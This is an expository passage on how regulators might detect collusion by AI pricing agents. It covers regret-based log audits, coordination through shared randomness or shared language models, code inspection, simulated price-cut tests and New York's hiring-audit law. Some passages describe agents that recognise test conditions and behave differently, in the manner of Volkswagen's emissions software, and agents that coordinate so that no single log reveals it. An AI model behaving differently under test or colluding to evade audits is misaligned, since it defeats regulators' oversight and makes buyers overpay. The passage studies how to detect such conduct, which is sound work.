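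Loyalty of this kind is common when products differ, so a court can't simply compare prices with costs. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, the competitive price was 47% above cost. Gal notes that costs can also be hard to define when several products share a service within a firm. A regulator would also have to watch quality, since a seller could comply with a price limit by offering a worse product.

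Comparing similar markets, as the petrol study did, avoids some of these estimates but stops working once every market has adopted the software. Tests of whether an agent chose well among its options don't need a price benchmark, but they measure the agent's behaviour rather than the price.

Even a perfect benchmark would not settle which firm to punish. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that when one retailer's fast software discourages a slower rival from cutting prices, the slower rival charges the most. In the online retail data that Brown and MacKay studied, some retailers with slower technology charged about 30% more for the same products. A rule that targeted the highest price would therefore penalise the slower retailer, even though the faster one's software had caused the high price.

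### Germany's rule on excessive fuel prices

Under a new section of Germany's competition act, a fuel supplier with market power may not charge wholesale prices that exceed its costs by an unreasonable amount. In proceedings before the cartel office, the supplier must now prove what its costs are and how they relate to its fuel. This reversal of the burden of proof is meant to make enforcement easier, according to a 2026 committee report of the Bundestag, the German parliament. It deals with part of the benchmark problem, because the supplier knows its own costs best. The office must still decide how large a gap between price and cost is unreasonable.

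The rule took effect in April 2026 as part of a package of fuel measures, according to the industry association en2x (2026), which opposes it. en2x also points out that the cartel office treats findings of abusive pricing as exceptional and legally demanding.

Getting the data has also taken time. The cartel office has been investigating whether oil companies used the Iran war to overcharge for fuel. Two refinery operators challenged its demands for information in court, according to n-tv's *Deutsche Ölkonzerne wehren sich gegen das Kartellamt* (2026). A court in Düsseldorf ruled that they had to comply, but the office did not promise quick results, according to n-tv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026).

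The same package contains a price rule that needs no benchmark. Under the government's bill in the Bundestag, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. An inspector can check compliance from the reported prices alone. However, a station can still respond immediately to a competitor's price cut, as stations did more often in markets where all of them had adopted the software.

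## Statistical tests of an agent's logged behaviour

A court could ask whether the seller could have earned more by changing its price, instead of estimating the competitive price. In the two-seller market, a seller that keeps charging 10 while its rival charges 10 earns 50 per round, but it could earn 60 by charging 8. A competing seller would cut its price to earn the extra 10. One that repeatedly doesn't is either pricing badly or keeping its price up for some other reason, such as fear of retaliation.

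*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit for collusion between sellers. It is an outcome rule, because the auditor reads a log of what the agent did in the market and never looks at its code. A seller counts as non-collusive if it responds almost as well as it could to the market it faces. The audit judges each seller separately, so a firm can comply whatever its rivals do. Two hotels that both charge more midweek, when business travellers arrive, would pass, since each is responding to demand.

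### From the log to a score

For each round, the seller logs the probability its agent gave to each price, the price the agent then drew at random, and the number of units sold. The log does not include rivals' prices. The auditor has to know that the agent drew its price using the logged probabilities, and Hartline and colleagues think a seller could prove this with modern cryptography.

The score is the seller's calibrated regret. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price the seller chose with another. The average gain from following it is

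R(σ) = (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)]

where T is the number of rounds, p is the price in a round, c is the unit cost and x(p) is the number of units the seller would sell at p in that round. An example of σ is "charge 8 whenever you charged 10, and otherwise change nothing". Calibrated regret is the value of R under the rule that makes it largest. The audit averages over all the prices the agent could have drawn in a round, so one unusual draw doesn't affect the score. The auditor can find the best replacement for each price separately and add up the gains, which takes only 225 comparisons for a menu of fifteen prices.

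The difficulty is that the log shows sales only at the price the seller actually charged. The random draws solve this. Suppose a seller charges 10 with a probability of 90% and 8 with a probability of 10%, while its rival stays at 10. The auditor divides the sales in each round by the probability of the price that produced them, and enters zero for the other price:

| Price | Rounds out of 100 | Units sold per round | Entry per round | Average entry over 100 rounds |
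|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 / 0.9 = 11.1 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 20 / 0.1 = 200 | 20 |

Each average in the last column is the sales the seller would make if it always charged the corresponding price. Given a cost of 5, the auditor can now calculate that a price of 8 would have earned the seller 60 in each round where it earned 50. The seller gave up 10 in each of these rounds, which make up 90% of the total, so its calibrated regret is 9.

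### The pass mark and the data it needs

The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because the entry for a price of 8 is 200 in some rounds and zero in most. The audit therefore adds a safety margin, which shrinks as the log grows and is larger if the seller rarely tries some of its prices. The regulator sets a target regret, r, and a seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin is no more than 2r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose true regret is at least 2r will very probably fail. There is no guarantee either way for a seller whose true regret is between r and 2r.

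Hartline and colleagues proved that this number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices on the menu, P is the highest price, m is the lowest probability the agent ever gives to a price, and α is the accepted chance of error. The formula measures sales as a share of the maximum possible, which is 20 units in the two-seller market, so a target regret of 4 per round is an r of 0.2. With an α of 5%, the seller in the table would need a log of about 12 million rounds, which would take more than a century at one price every five minutes. Halving the target regret would quadruple the number of rounds.

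The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, but an auditor might need far less in a well-behaved market. The number is higher because Hartline and colleagues assume little about demand, which could even change from round to round in the way least favourable to the seller.

### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit also requires the agent to give every price on its menu some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller may have good reasons to leave some prices out, such as knowing that they are hopeless or preferring 2.99 to 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped the requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For a price the seller left out, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log. Since customers do not buy more when the price rises, sales at an untried price can't exceed those at the nearest lower price the seller tried.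 If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. The resulting score is called the seller's pessimistic regret.

This helps a seller that leaves small gaps in its menu of prices. Suppose two sellers each charge 8 and sell 10 units, and one of them sometimes tries 10 but never 8.10. The auditor assumes that this seller would also have sold 10 units at 8.10, for a profit of 31 instead of 30. That adds at most 1 to its regret.

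Large gaps in the log are still a problem. A seller that always charges 8 and never tries 10 is behaving competitively, but its log doesn't show that a price of 10 would have lost it customers. The auditor must assume that the seller would have sold 10 units at 10 and earned 50, which gives the seller a pessimistic regret of 20. The seller fails the audit unless it sometimes charges the higher price to show that few people would pay it. Hartline and colleagues proved that no audit can avoid this kind of error without also passing sellers with high regret. They put the burden on the seller to produce enough information.

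The 2025 paper also covers sellers that can't or won't reveal their agents' probabilities. An auditor can estimate these from the prices charged over time, as long as the agent changes its behaviour slowly. A low learning rate would ensure that, but the paper leaves open how to confirm it from the data alone. This version of the audit would therefore require someone to check a design parameter.

### Any plausible cost

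So far the auditor has known that the unit cost is 5. In practice, it may know only a range. The audit then calculates the seller's regret at every cost in the range and uses the lowest result. For a seller that always charges 10 against a rival at 10, the figures are:

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at 10 | Profit at 8 | Regret from staying at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
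| 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

If the auditor must accept a cost of 6 or more as plausible, the seller has no regret and passes with the same conduct that failed at a cost of 5. With a target regret of 4, the audit reliably fails this seller only if the range of plausible costs ends at 5.2 or below.

Hartline and colleagues knowingly accepted this gap. They reason that a regulator can't know what a seller is thinking, and that human sellers could always collude by acting as if their costs were higher. The audit is meant to reduce the problem of policing algorithms to the existing problem of policing people. The same reasoning applies to a seller that acts as if it lacked information that would have led it to charge less.

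The comparison with people is not entirely convincing, because many pricing agents take the seller's cost as an input. Hartline and colleagues mention this possibility for algorithms that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay recommend to their sellers. If the software logs the cost a seller enters, the auditor could require prices that are competitive at that cost. A seller could still enter a false figure, but that would leave written evidence.

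The gap can also arise without anyone lying. The 2025 paper simulated two Q-learning agents without memory, whose true costs were 0.10 and 0.20. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor accepted a cost three times as high. The agent had the correct figure throughout, so a log of its inputs would have revealed the true cost.

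These scores come from a million rounds and leave out the safety margin. Each agent chose from nineteen prices and experimented in only 1% of rounds, and the formula requires hundreds of trillions of rounds to test such an agent. The simulation shows what an auditor with accurate estimates would conclude, but a real auditor applying the full test would have failed both agents for lack of data.

American antitrust law has per se rules, which forbid a practice outright, and the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the practice in its context. Hartline and colleagues present the audit as a per se rule and suggest using the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable. Somebody must then investigate costs, which brings back part of the problem of finding a competitive price, but demand can still be inferred from the log. Germany's new fuel rule, which requires suppliers to prove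 their own costs, would fit well with such an audit.

### When only one seller passes

A log that shows no regret does not guarantee low prices if the rival's log is different. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied markets in which one seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm and a second seller then sets prices in its own interest. Prices can end up near the monopoly level even though neither seller threatens the other.

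In a small example market, one customer arrives per round and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, at any price up to 10. Costs are zero, prices are whole numbers, and sellers with equal prices share the sale. Competition would bring the price down to 2 or less. If the second seller instead charges 10 in a random half of the rounds and 5 in the other half, whatever happens, the learner learns that its best price is 9. It then makes the sale in half of the rounds and earns 4.5 per round on average, compared with 4 if it charged 4 and made every sale. Customers pay 7 on average, and the second seller earns an average of 2.5 per round, compared with at most 1 if both competed.

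The second seller never reacts, so it can't be punishing its rival. The learner has no calibrated regret once it has settled at 9, and would pass the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which holds for any learner without regret and any second seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They also showed that the two strategies can form an equilibrium, in which neither seller would gain by switching algorithms.

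The 2025 paper replies that the second seller would fail the audit. With the learner charging 9, that seller could have earned 8 in every round by charging 8, so its calibrated regret is 5.5. Prices are guaranteed to be competitive only if both sellers pass, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree. A regulator that audited only the largest firm, or only the firms that volunteered, could therefore find nothing wrong while buyers overpaid.

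The second seller could object that it isn't making a mistake. If it moved to 8 permanently, the learner would soon undercut it and win every sale. Calibrated regret doesn't account for this because it holds the rival's prices fixed. Hartline and colleagues regard profits that depend on steering a rival's response as collusive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* adds that nobody could distinguish such a seller from an ignorant one that posts a high price, and that neither is competing. Both sellers fail the audit, which is harsh on the ignorant one. The 2025 paper defends this on the grounds that firms adopt pricing algorithms to make money and can easily obtain good ones.

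### A weaker measure of regret

A regulator could use a more lenient score, external regret, which compares a seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned. In the two-seller market, this gives the same result as calibrated regret, because a price of 8 earns more than a price of 10 whatever the rival charges. The two measures differ when a seller varies its price using information the auditor doesn't have.

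In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognise customers who would pay no more than 0.50 for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Calibrated regret detects this because it is calculated separately for each price.

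The 2025 paper strengthened the case by showing that sellers can exploit the weaker measure even without such information. Many common algorithms favour whichever price has the highest total earnings so far. A rival can make one price profitable for a while and then change its own behaviour. The old total then keeps the algorithm at that price long after it stops being the best choice. The paper constructs a market in which both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of rounds, both profit from it, and neither has external regret in the long run. An algorithm that minimises calibrated regret is harder to exploit this way because, each time it switches price, it starts a new record of what every price would have earned.

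A result from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues supports leniency. They show that prices become competitive if the cheapest seller wins every customer and both sellers use algorithms of this common type. They do not claim this for more complex markets. Applying the result also requires knowing which algorithms the sellers use, and auditing the log was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Coordination that no single log reveals

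Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that sellers can coordinate while each one's own record looks competitive. Their argument concerns auctions, but the idea also works in the two-seller market. Suppose each seller charges 10 in a random half of the rounds and 8 in the rest. If the sellers draw their prices independently, each earns 37.5 on average. If they use the same random number, so that their prices always match, each earns 40. Either way, each seller's prices are an even mixture of 10s and 8s in random order, so a test of only one seller's prices can't distinguish the two cases.

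The sellers could coordinate without exchanging messages during the game by applying the same secret formula to public information, such as the round number. In the auctions Xu and colleagues study, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so the auctioneer earns less when bids rise and fall together. With two bidders whose bids range evenly from 0 to 1, the winning bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent and 1/2 if they are always equal. Xu and colleagues proved that a test of one bidder's history flags such coordinating bidders exactly as often as it flags honest ones, however much data it has. The proof assumes that the bidders share a new random number in every round. If the shared number changes only gradually, a test can find a pattern over time in each bidder's own bids.

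This proof does not apply to tests that compare bidders. In 2022, Chassang, Kawai and their co-authors published such a test for procurement auctions, where firms bid for a contract. Like the audit, it calculates what a firm would have gained by bidding differently. Hartline and colleagues explain that the test works even if costs change from one auction to the next, but that it needs every participant's bids. A public body that runs the auctions has these bids, but an auditor with one shop's log does not.

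Xu and colleagues also make a more conditional argument about calibrated regret, which depends on sales as well as prices. In the two-seller illustration, an independent seller gives up 10 or 20 each time it charges 10, depending on its rival's price, so its regret is 7.5 on average. A coordinating seller gives up only 10 each time, so its regret is 5. A threshold lenient enough to pass the independent seller would also pass the coordinating one. In simulated auctions, regret also fell as coordination increased.

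This can defeat an audit only if honest sellers vary their prices in ways that cost them profit and the regulator is willing to tolerate that variation. If the variation reflects private knowledge about demand, honest sellers have little regret and the regulator can set a strict threshold. Xu and colleagues consider costly variation plausible but don't prove that it is common. Their finding that coordination never adds to regret comes only from simulations, and they leave the general claim as a conjecture.

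The audit's method of estimating sales creates another obstacle for the coordinating sellers, because it assumes that a seller's random draws are unrelated to its rival's prices. In the illustration, a coordinating seller sells 10 units at either price, since its rival always matches it. The auditor would conclude that customers don't care about the price and that the seller should have charged 10 every time it charged 8. The seller's estimated regret would be 10, higher than the honest seller's 7.5. To bring the estimate down to the true figure of 5, the seller would have to log the probabilities it used after seeing the shared number and also run some independent experiments.

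### Shared models and a real auction

Sellers might coordinate in this way without intending to if their agents use the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested twenty models from nineteen developers, mostly small or older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They gave each model three prompts and had the resulting sixty agents bid on the same series of 200 orders. They then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain and measured how closely the remainders moved together.

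At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.053 between agents that shared a model and 0.0001 between agents that did not. The first figure is clearly above zero but very small, and it varied from 0.17 to −0.05 across developers. It also shrank as the temperature rose:

| Temperature | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
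| 1.0 | −0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. This would be a design rule, though not every model allows the change. The evidence for the trend is fairly good, but the experiment did not establish how much money such weak coordination would cost an auctioneer.

An auditor with every bidder's records could look for pairs of bidders whose bids move together. In simulations, this test caught the coordinating bidders every time. To see whether it would work in practice, Xu and colleagues examined auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added to the chain. Their data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

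Many pairs of builders had closely related bids, often because one operator was running several of them, which is legal. Even after the researchers removed the pairs they could identify, a test that flagged only 5% of the rest would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, which is 20 to 32 times the threshold that random error alone would require. Among pairs with long shared histories, using thirty times as many rounds lowered the threshold only from 0.910 to 0.893. Xu and colleagues estimate that five coordinating builders could stay below the threshold and still take 4.6% to 10.6% of the auction revenue.

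These figures depend on the remaining pairs having been honest, which nobody has verified. If some were coordinating, the true threshold would be lower. Block builders do not use language models to bid, so the two studies don't show that shared models cause harm in this market.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Because legal and illegal coordination looked the same in the data, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the participants' squared market shares. Ten participants with equal shares give an index of 0.1, but if two operators each control five of them, the index calculated by operator is 0.5.

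On one day of Ethereum auctions, the concentration index was 0.066 when all 40 bidding identities were treated as separate. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 participants and raised the index to 0.228. Also grouping identities whose bids moved together left 20 and raised it to 0.278. The market was therefore quite concentrated, although it looked competitive when each identity was counted separately. The index was based on leading bids rather than wins, and about half of the builders active that day had no operator label.

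A regulator could use a count of this kind to decide where to look, but it would not be proof of wrongdoing. The count would also be hard to extend to sellers that share a language model, because the method for finding common operators worked with correlations of around 0.80, far above the 0.053 for agents with a common model. A regulator would therefore have to ask the sellers which model they use.

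### Passing as a safe harbour

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* suggests safe harbours, which would protect firms from liability if their algorithms pass statistical tests on data from actual use. The 2024 paper raised the stricter possibility of requiring every pricing algorithm to keep passing such tests.

Either way, a firm would have to let its agent experiment. Hartline and colleagues showed that a firm can add experimentation to almost any good algorithm by having separate software occasionally replace the agent's price with a random one. The agent doesn't have to report any probabilities, so this should also work for a language model. In the two-seller market, suppose both sellers charge 8, and one of them picks its price at random in 10% of rounds. That seller charges 10 in 5% of rounds and loses 20 each time,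 so the experiments cost it 1 per round out of a profit of 30. They also add only 1 to its regret, well within a target of 4. But its customers face the higher price in 5% of rounds.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. With so few experiments, the formula requires about 45 million rounds. A marketplace that ran 1,000 auctions per second would produce them in half a day, but a petrol station that changed its price twenty times a day would need thousands of years. Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit suits online markets with very frequent transactions. The audit also assumes that the seller's cost stays the same throughout.

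If a firm can't produce enough data to pass the test, a general duty to pass would make its algorithm illegal even if its prices were competitive. Under a safe harbour, the firm would only go without the protection, and a regulator would need other evidence to act against it.

Wrongly passing a firm does more damage under a safe harbour, because the firm gains immunity. A seller that charges 10 at a true cost of 5 could gain immunity if the audit accepted a cost of 6 as plausible. The learner that charges 9 in the market without threats could gain it too, even though its customers pay several times the competitive price. A cautious legislature might therefore protect only sellers that log their true costs, and only where their main rivals also pass. It would also have to exclude price-fixing agreements from the protection, since the audit can't show whether the owners have made one.

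Chassang and Ortner proposed a different way to enforce a similar standard in 2023. As the 2025 paper describes it, the regulator would require each seller to attach a second program, a "pricing wrapper", to its pricing program, which ensures that the two together have little regret. This would turn the standard into a design rule, because a seller would comply by installing the wrapper rather than producing a log. The seller wouldn't have to wait for millions of rounds, but the regulator would have to check that the wrapper was running.

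An audit of the log can't certify the algorithm itself. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that secretly flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes the audit, which is the right result under an outcome rule because the seller did no harm. They proved that no test of the data could measure the regret of the whole algorithm, including the program that didn't run. Protection would therefore have to be limited to the period the log covers, and the seller would have to pass another audit to be protected for the next period.

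## Code inspection, pre-release testing and the record of audits

A log records how an agent behaved in the situations that arose, but not how it would have responded to a price cut that no rival made. That response depends on the agent's learned strategy, which a regulator could restrict directly. The firm could still choose its agent's settings and its prices, but some ways of responding to rivals would be illegal.

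### Prohibited strategies

In 2018, Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties that support prices above the competitive level. He reasoned that an investigator can examine software but not a manager's mind. According to Hartline and colleagues, he proposed that an investigator look for these properties by reading the program's source code or by dynamic testing, which means running the agent on simulated inputs to see how it responds.

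Nobody has yet drawn up the list of prohibited properties. Nazzini and Henderson explain that Harrington wanted researchers to run learning algorithms in simulated markets and look for properties present when prices end up high but absent when prices end up competitive.

The definition would have to be narrow. An agent that remembers one round in the two-seller market has sixteen possible strategies, and in twelve of them its price depends on what the rival last charged. Only four of the twelve keep the price at 10 while the rival does the same and drop to 8 after an undercut. A ban on responding to a rival's last price would also cover the other eight, including one that charges 8 whenever the rival last charged 10. Even a ban on only those four would cover some ordinary software, since one of them copies the rival's last price.

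Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Science*, with Harrington as a co-author. They compare the places where an investigator could look for collusion:

| Possible evidence | Human sellers | Learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Takes place, and investigators can discover it | Does not take place |
| Pricing rule | Hidden in people's heads | Hidden, but investigators can discover it |
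| High prices | Visible but hard to judge | Visible but hard to judge |

Software changes only the middle row. The article suggests two ways to use that row in law. One is to ban certain pricing algorithms, perhaps as an "unfair method of competition" under American law. The other is to hold firms responsible for whatever pricing rules their algorithms learn, which would give them a reason to monitor the algorithms themselves.

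Gal describes the proposal as requiring a regulator to approve each algorithm before a firm could use it. The *Science* article doesn't propose this, and its tests could equally take place after a complaint. Approval in advance could stop a collusive agent before any buyer overpaid, but the regulator would have to predict the market the agent was going to enter, whereas a later investigator can reconstruct that market from records.

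### What the code contains

Reading source code works best when a person wrote the offending instruction. If a developer taught an agent strategies for coordinating, or gave it a target price that rivals could converge on, an inspector might find the relevant lines. Gal would prohibit both practices unless they had an offsetting benefit to competition.

When an agent learned the strategy by itself, its code may contain nothing suspicious. A Q-learning agent's code consists mainly of the updating formula and the rule for exploring. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, some runs of the same program ended in a punishing equilibrium and others did not, and an inspector could not have predicted which by reading the program.

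The agent's strategy is in its table of estimates, so the inspector needs a copy of the table as well as the code. Picking the price with the highest estimate in each row gives the complete strategy. The table changes as the agent learns, so a copy made during an investigation may differ from the one that set the suspect prices. A firm would have to save dated copies.

A neural network has no such table. Its strategy is spread across many internal weights, and Hartline and colleagues say its source code gives little information about its behaviour. They add that a detailed review needs expensive experts and could leak a developer's trade secrets.

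Publishing the code would create a different problem. Gal points out that a seller who can read a rival's algorithm knows how it will react before setting a first price, so the two might coordinate without trial and error. Disclosing it only to the regulator would avoid this.

In *Science*, Calvano and colleagues suggest that computer scientists might add a second program that describes an agent's strategy in words. That description would still need to be checked against what the agent does, as would the notes that language-model agents write.

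### A forced price cut

Dynamic testing doesn't require understanding the code. Calvano and colleagues propose reusing the forced price cut from their original experiment, trying many different cuts while holding costs and demand fixed. A price war followed by a return to the old prices would be a sign of collusion. The *Science* article distinguishes this pattern from healthy competition because the low prices appear only after somebody cuts and don't last. It also suggests looking for prices that copy each other's movements and for a stronger response to a rival's price cut than to its price increase.

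The test can reveal retaliation against price cuts, which may never appear in market data. If the threat of retaliation works, no seller undercuts the others, so there is no retaliation to observe. When prices do fall together in a real market, the cause may be lower costs or weaker demand, both of which a tester can hold constant.

Nazzini and Henderson see a further advantage over testing people, since an algorithm should respond the same way to identical inputs, whether real or simulated. They recommend running a separate copy of the agent so that the live version doesn't learn from the test. The tester can also freeze parts of the copy, although this may make its behaviour less realistic.

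A tester has to know the seller's costs to interpret the result, because the same prices can come from retaliation or from ordinary profit-seeking. Suppose an agent copies its rival's last price. If the tester forces the rival to cut its price from 10 to 8, the agent also drops to 8, then returns to 10 once the rival has. If each unit costs 5, this is retaliation, because a price of 8 earns more than 10 in any single round, whatever the rival charges. If each unit costs 7, a seller earns most by matching its rival at either price, so the agent is only giving the most profitable reply to the last price it saw.

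A test that finds no punishment can be just as misleading. The bandit agents, Lee's Gemini agents and the seller that raised prices in the market without threats all kept prices high with little or no punishment.

### The market inside the test

Gal argues that the law must say clearly which pricing rules it prohibits, but that whether a rule leads to coordination often depends on the simulated market in which the regulator tests it. She calls this the problem of identification. She asks whether the number of rivals in the simulation, and the differences between their products, should match the market as it is, as it will probably become, or as it might be in theory. She also asks how much time the agents should have to learn, and what the test should assume about how rivals make decisions.

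The choice of rival can reverse the result even in the two-seller market. Suppose the agent under test charges 10 if both prices matched in the last round and 8 if they differed. The tester forces the rival to charge 8 in round 1. The rival then either follows the same rule as the agent or returns to 10 for good:

| Round | Rival with the same rule | Agent | Rival that returns to 10 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
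| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the first rival, the tester sees one round of punishment followed by a return to the high price. With the second, the agent keeps its price at 8 indefinitely, as if it had learned that undercutting was profitable. The agent's strategy is the same in both columns. A regulator that tested every agent against one standard opponent might therefore approve an agent that would collude with a copy of itself.

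A short test creates a similar problem. In the original experiment, trained agents lost most of their profit gain when they met new partners, but later recovered it. A regulator that paired a trained agent with an unfamiliar rival and stopped the test early would see only the drop.

The work of testing grows quickly as the regulator varies more conditions. Five kinds of rival, five cost levels, five patterns of demand and three lengths of learning make 375 combinations, each of which needs repeated runs because learning is partly random. Gal notes that the regulator might have to repeat the tests when the market or the algorithm changes. Suppliers also often adapt pricing software to a particular firm's systems and problems, so results for one firm may not apply to another.

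A regulator must also decide what to do with an agent that fails. In a table-based agent, the offending part can be a single entry. An engineer could change the response to an undercut from 8 to 10 and leave everything else alone, although an agent that kept learning might change it back. In a deep-learning agent, it may be impossible to separate the strategy from the rest of the program. Gal concludes that a regulator would then have to prohibit the whole algorithm, including whatever made it useful. Calvano and colleagues hope to constrain the learning process so that it never arrives at a collusive rule, but in 2020 they left this for future research.

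Harrington has since worked on a test that doesn't require examining the code. It concerns rivals that agree to adopt the same supplier's pricing algorithm, a narrower problem than agents that learn to collude independently. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, he found that under such an agreement, the algorithm's prices rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters charge more on average than other firms. Investigators can look for both patterns in price data to support other proof of an illegal agreement.

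### Products that recognise a test

A firm may also try to deceive the tester, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and kept pollution low during the test, but the cars polluted more on the road. Hartline and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning that a firm could hide the inputs on which its pricing agent colludes.

A pricing agent would not need elaborate software to behave differently in a test. A simulation might hold costs and demand fixed to isolate the effect of a price cut, whereas real ones fluctuate. A developer could therefore tell the agent to charge 8 whenever its cost and sales had been perfectly steady for 100 rounds. Algorithms do respond identically to identical inputs, but that makes testing reliable only if the agent can't distinguish test inputs from real inputs. Some AI models can also recognise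 a test without being programmed to.

A tester could try all 225 situations that the table-based agent in the original experiment faced, but couldn't check every possible input to a language-model agent. An agent that sees 100 periods of two sellers' prices, with fifteen prices to choose from, could face 225¹⁰⁰ different histories, a number with 236 digits. Hartline and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and their regret audit uses market data for this reason. An agent selling to real customers, like a car on an ordinary road, also has no test to recognise and adapt to.

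### Tests of working systems

Some of the most successful audits have examined systems while they were in use. Nazzini and Henderson call an audit empirical if it observes an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and technical if it examines the underlying code or data. The European Commission used an empirical audit in its case against Google, which it accused of favouring its own shopping service over competitors in search results. The Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. It also simulated swapping the order of results and found that the same result drew more traffic when it appeared higher up, which showed how demotion harmed the competing services. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

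Outsiders can sometimes audit a system without any legal powers. In 2015, researchers simulated 43 copies of Uber's smartphone app for four weeks to study how the company raises fares at busy times.

Both systems respond to users, so an investigator could observe them by acting as a user. A pricing agent also responds to competitors. To see how it reacts to being undercut, an investigator would have to obtain a copy of the agent or persuade a competing seller to cut its price. Nazzini and Henderson suggest that regulators could receive powers to make companies help with tests. They also recognise that an empirical audit usually can't show which part of the program caused the behaviour or how to correct it, whereas a technical audit might.

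### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since 2023, the law has required employers to have these tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the report, and post a notice with the job listing. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

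The employer hires its own auditor, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if the report discloses the choice. The city agency has said that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's findings, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

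For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. How many employers broke the law is unknown, because one that posts nothing may not use an AI hiring tool, and neither applicants nor regulators can tell from outside whether it does. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that most of the employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in jargon.

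A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's newsletter as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It relied on complaints but received only two in two years, and misrouted calls may be part of the reason. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

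The penalties are also small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service. A large employer could easily regard them as a cost of doing business. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

These figures show that few audits became public and that the agency rarely noticed when one was missing. They don't measure how well the audits detect bias. A pricing law with the same structure would probably have the same problems, whether its audits examined code, strategies or prices. A seller could choose a lenient auditor, exclude a period with unfavorable data, or claim that the law didn't cover its software.

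### Screening bids for cartels

Competition authorities have more experience with screens, a different kind of audit that looks for signs of a cartel in bids for public contracts. The firms in a cartel decide in advance who will win, and the others submit bids that are meant to lose. These bids tend to differ less from each other than honest ones. Screens measure such patterns and flag suspicious tenders for investigation. They examine the bidders' behaviour and need no access to their software.

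Nazzini and Henderson report results from a study by Huber, Imhof and Ishii, who trained statistical models on tenders from Japan and Switzerland. The percentages are the shares of tenders that the models classified correctly:

| Training and testing | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Japanese tenders for both | 93–97% |
| One country for training, the other for testing, several methods combined | 82–88% |
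| The same, with a single method (random forest) | 58–62% |
| Several methods combined, after adjusting for each country's averages | 85–90% |

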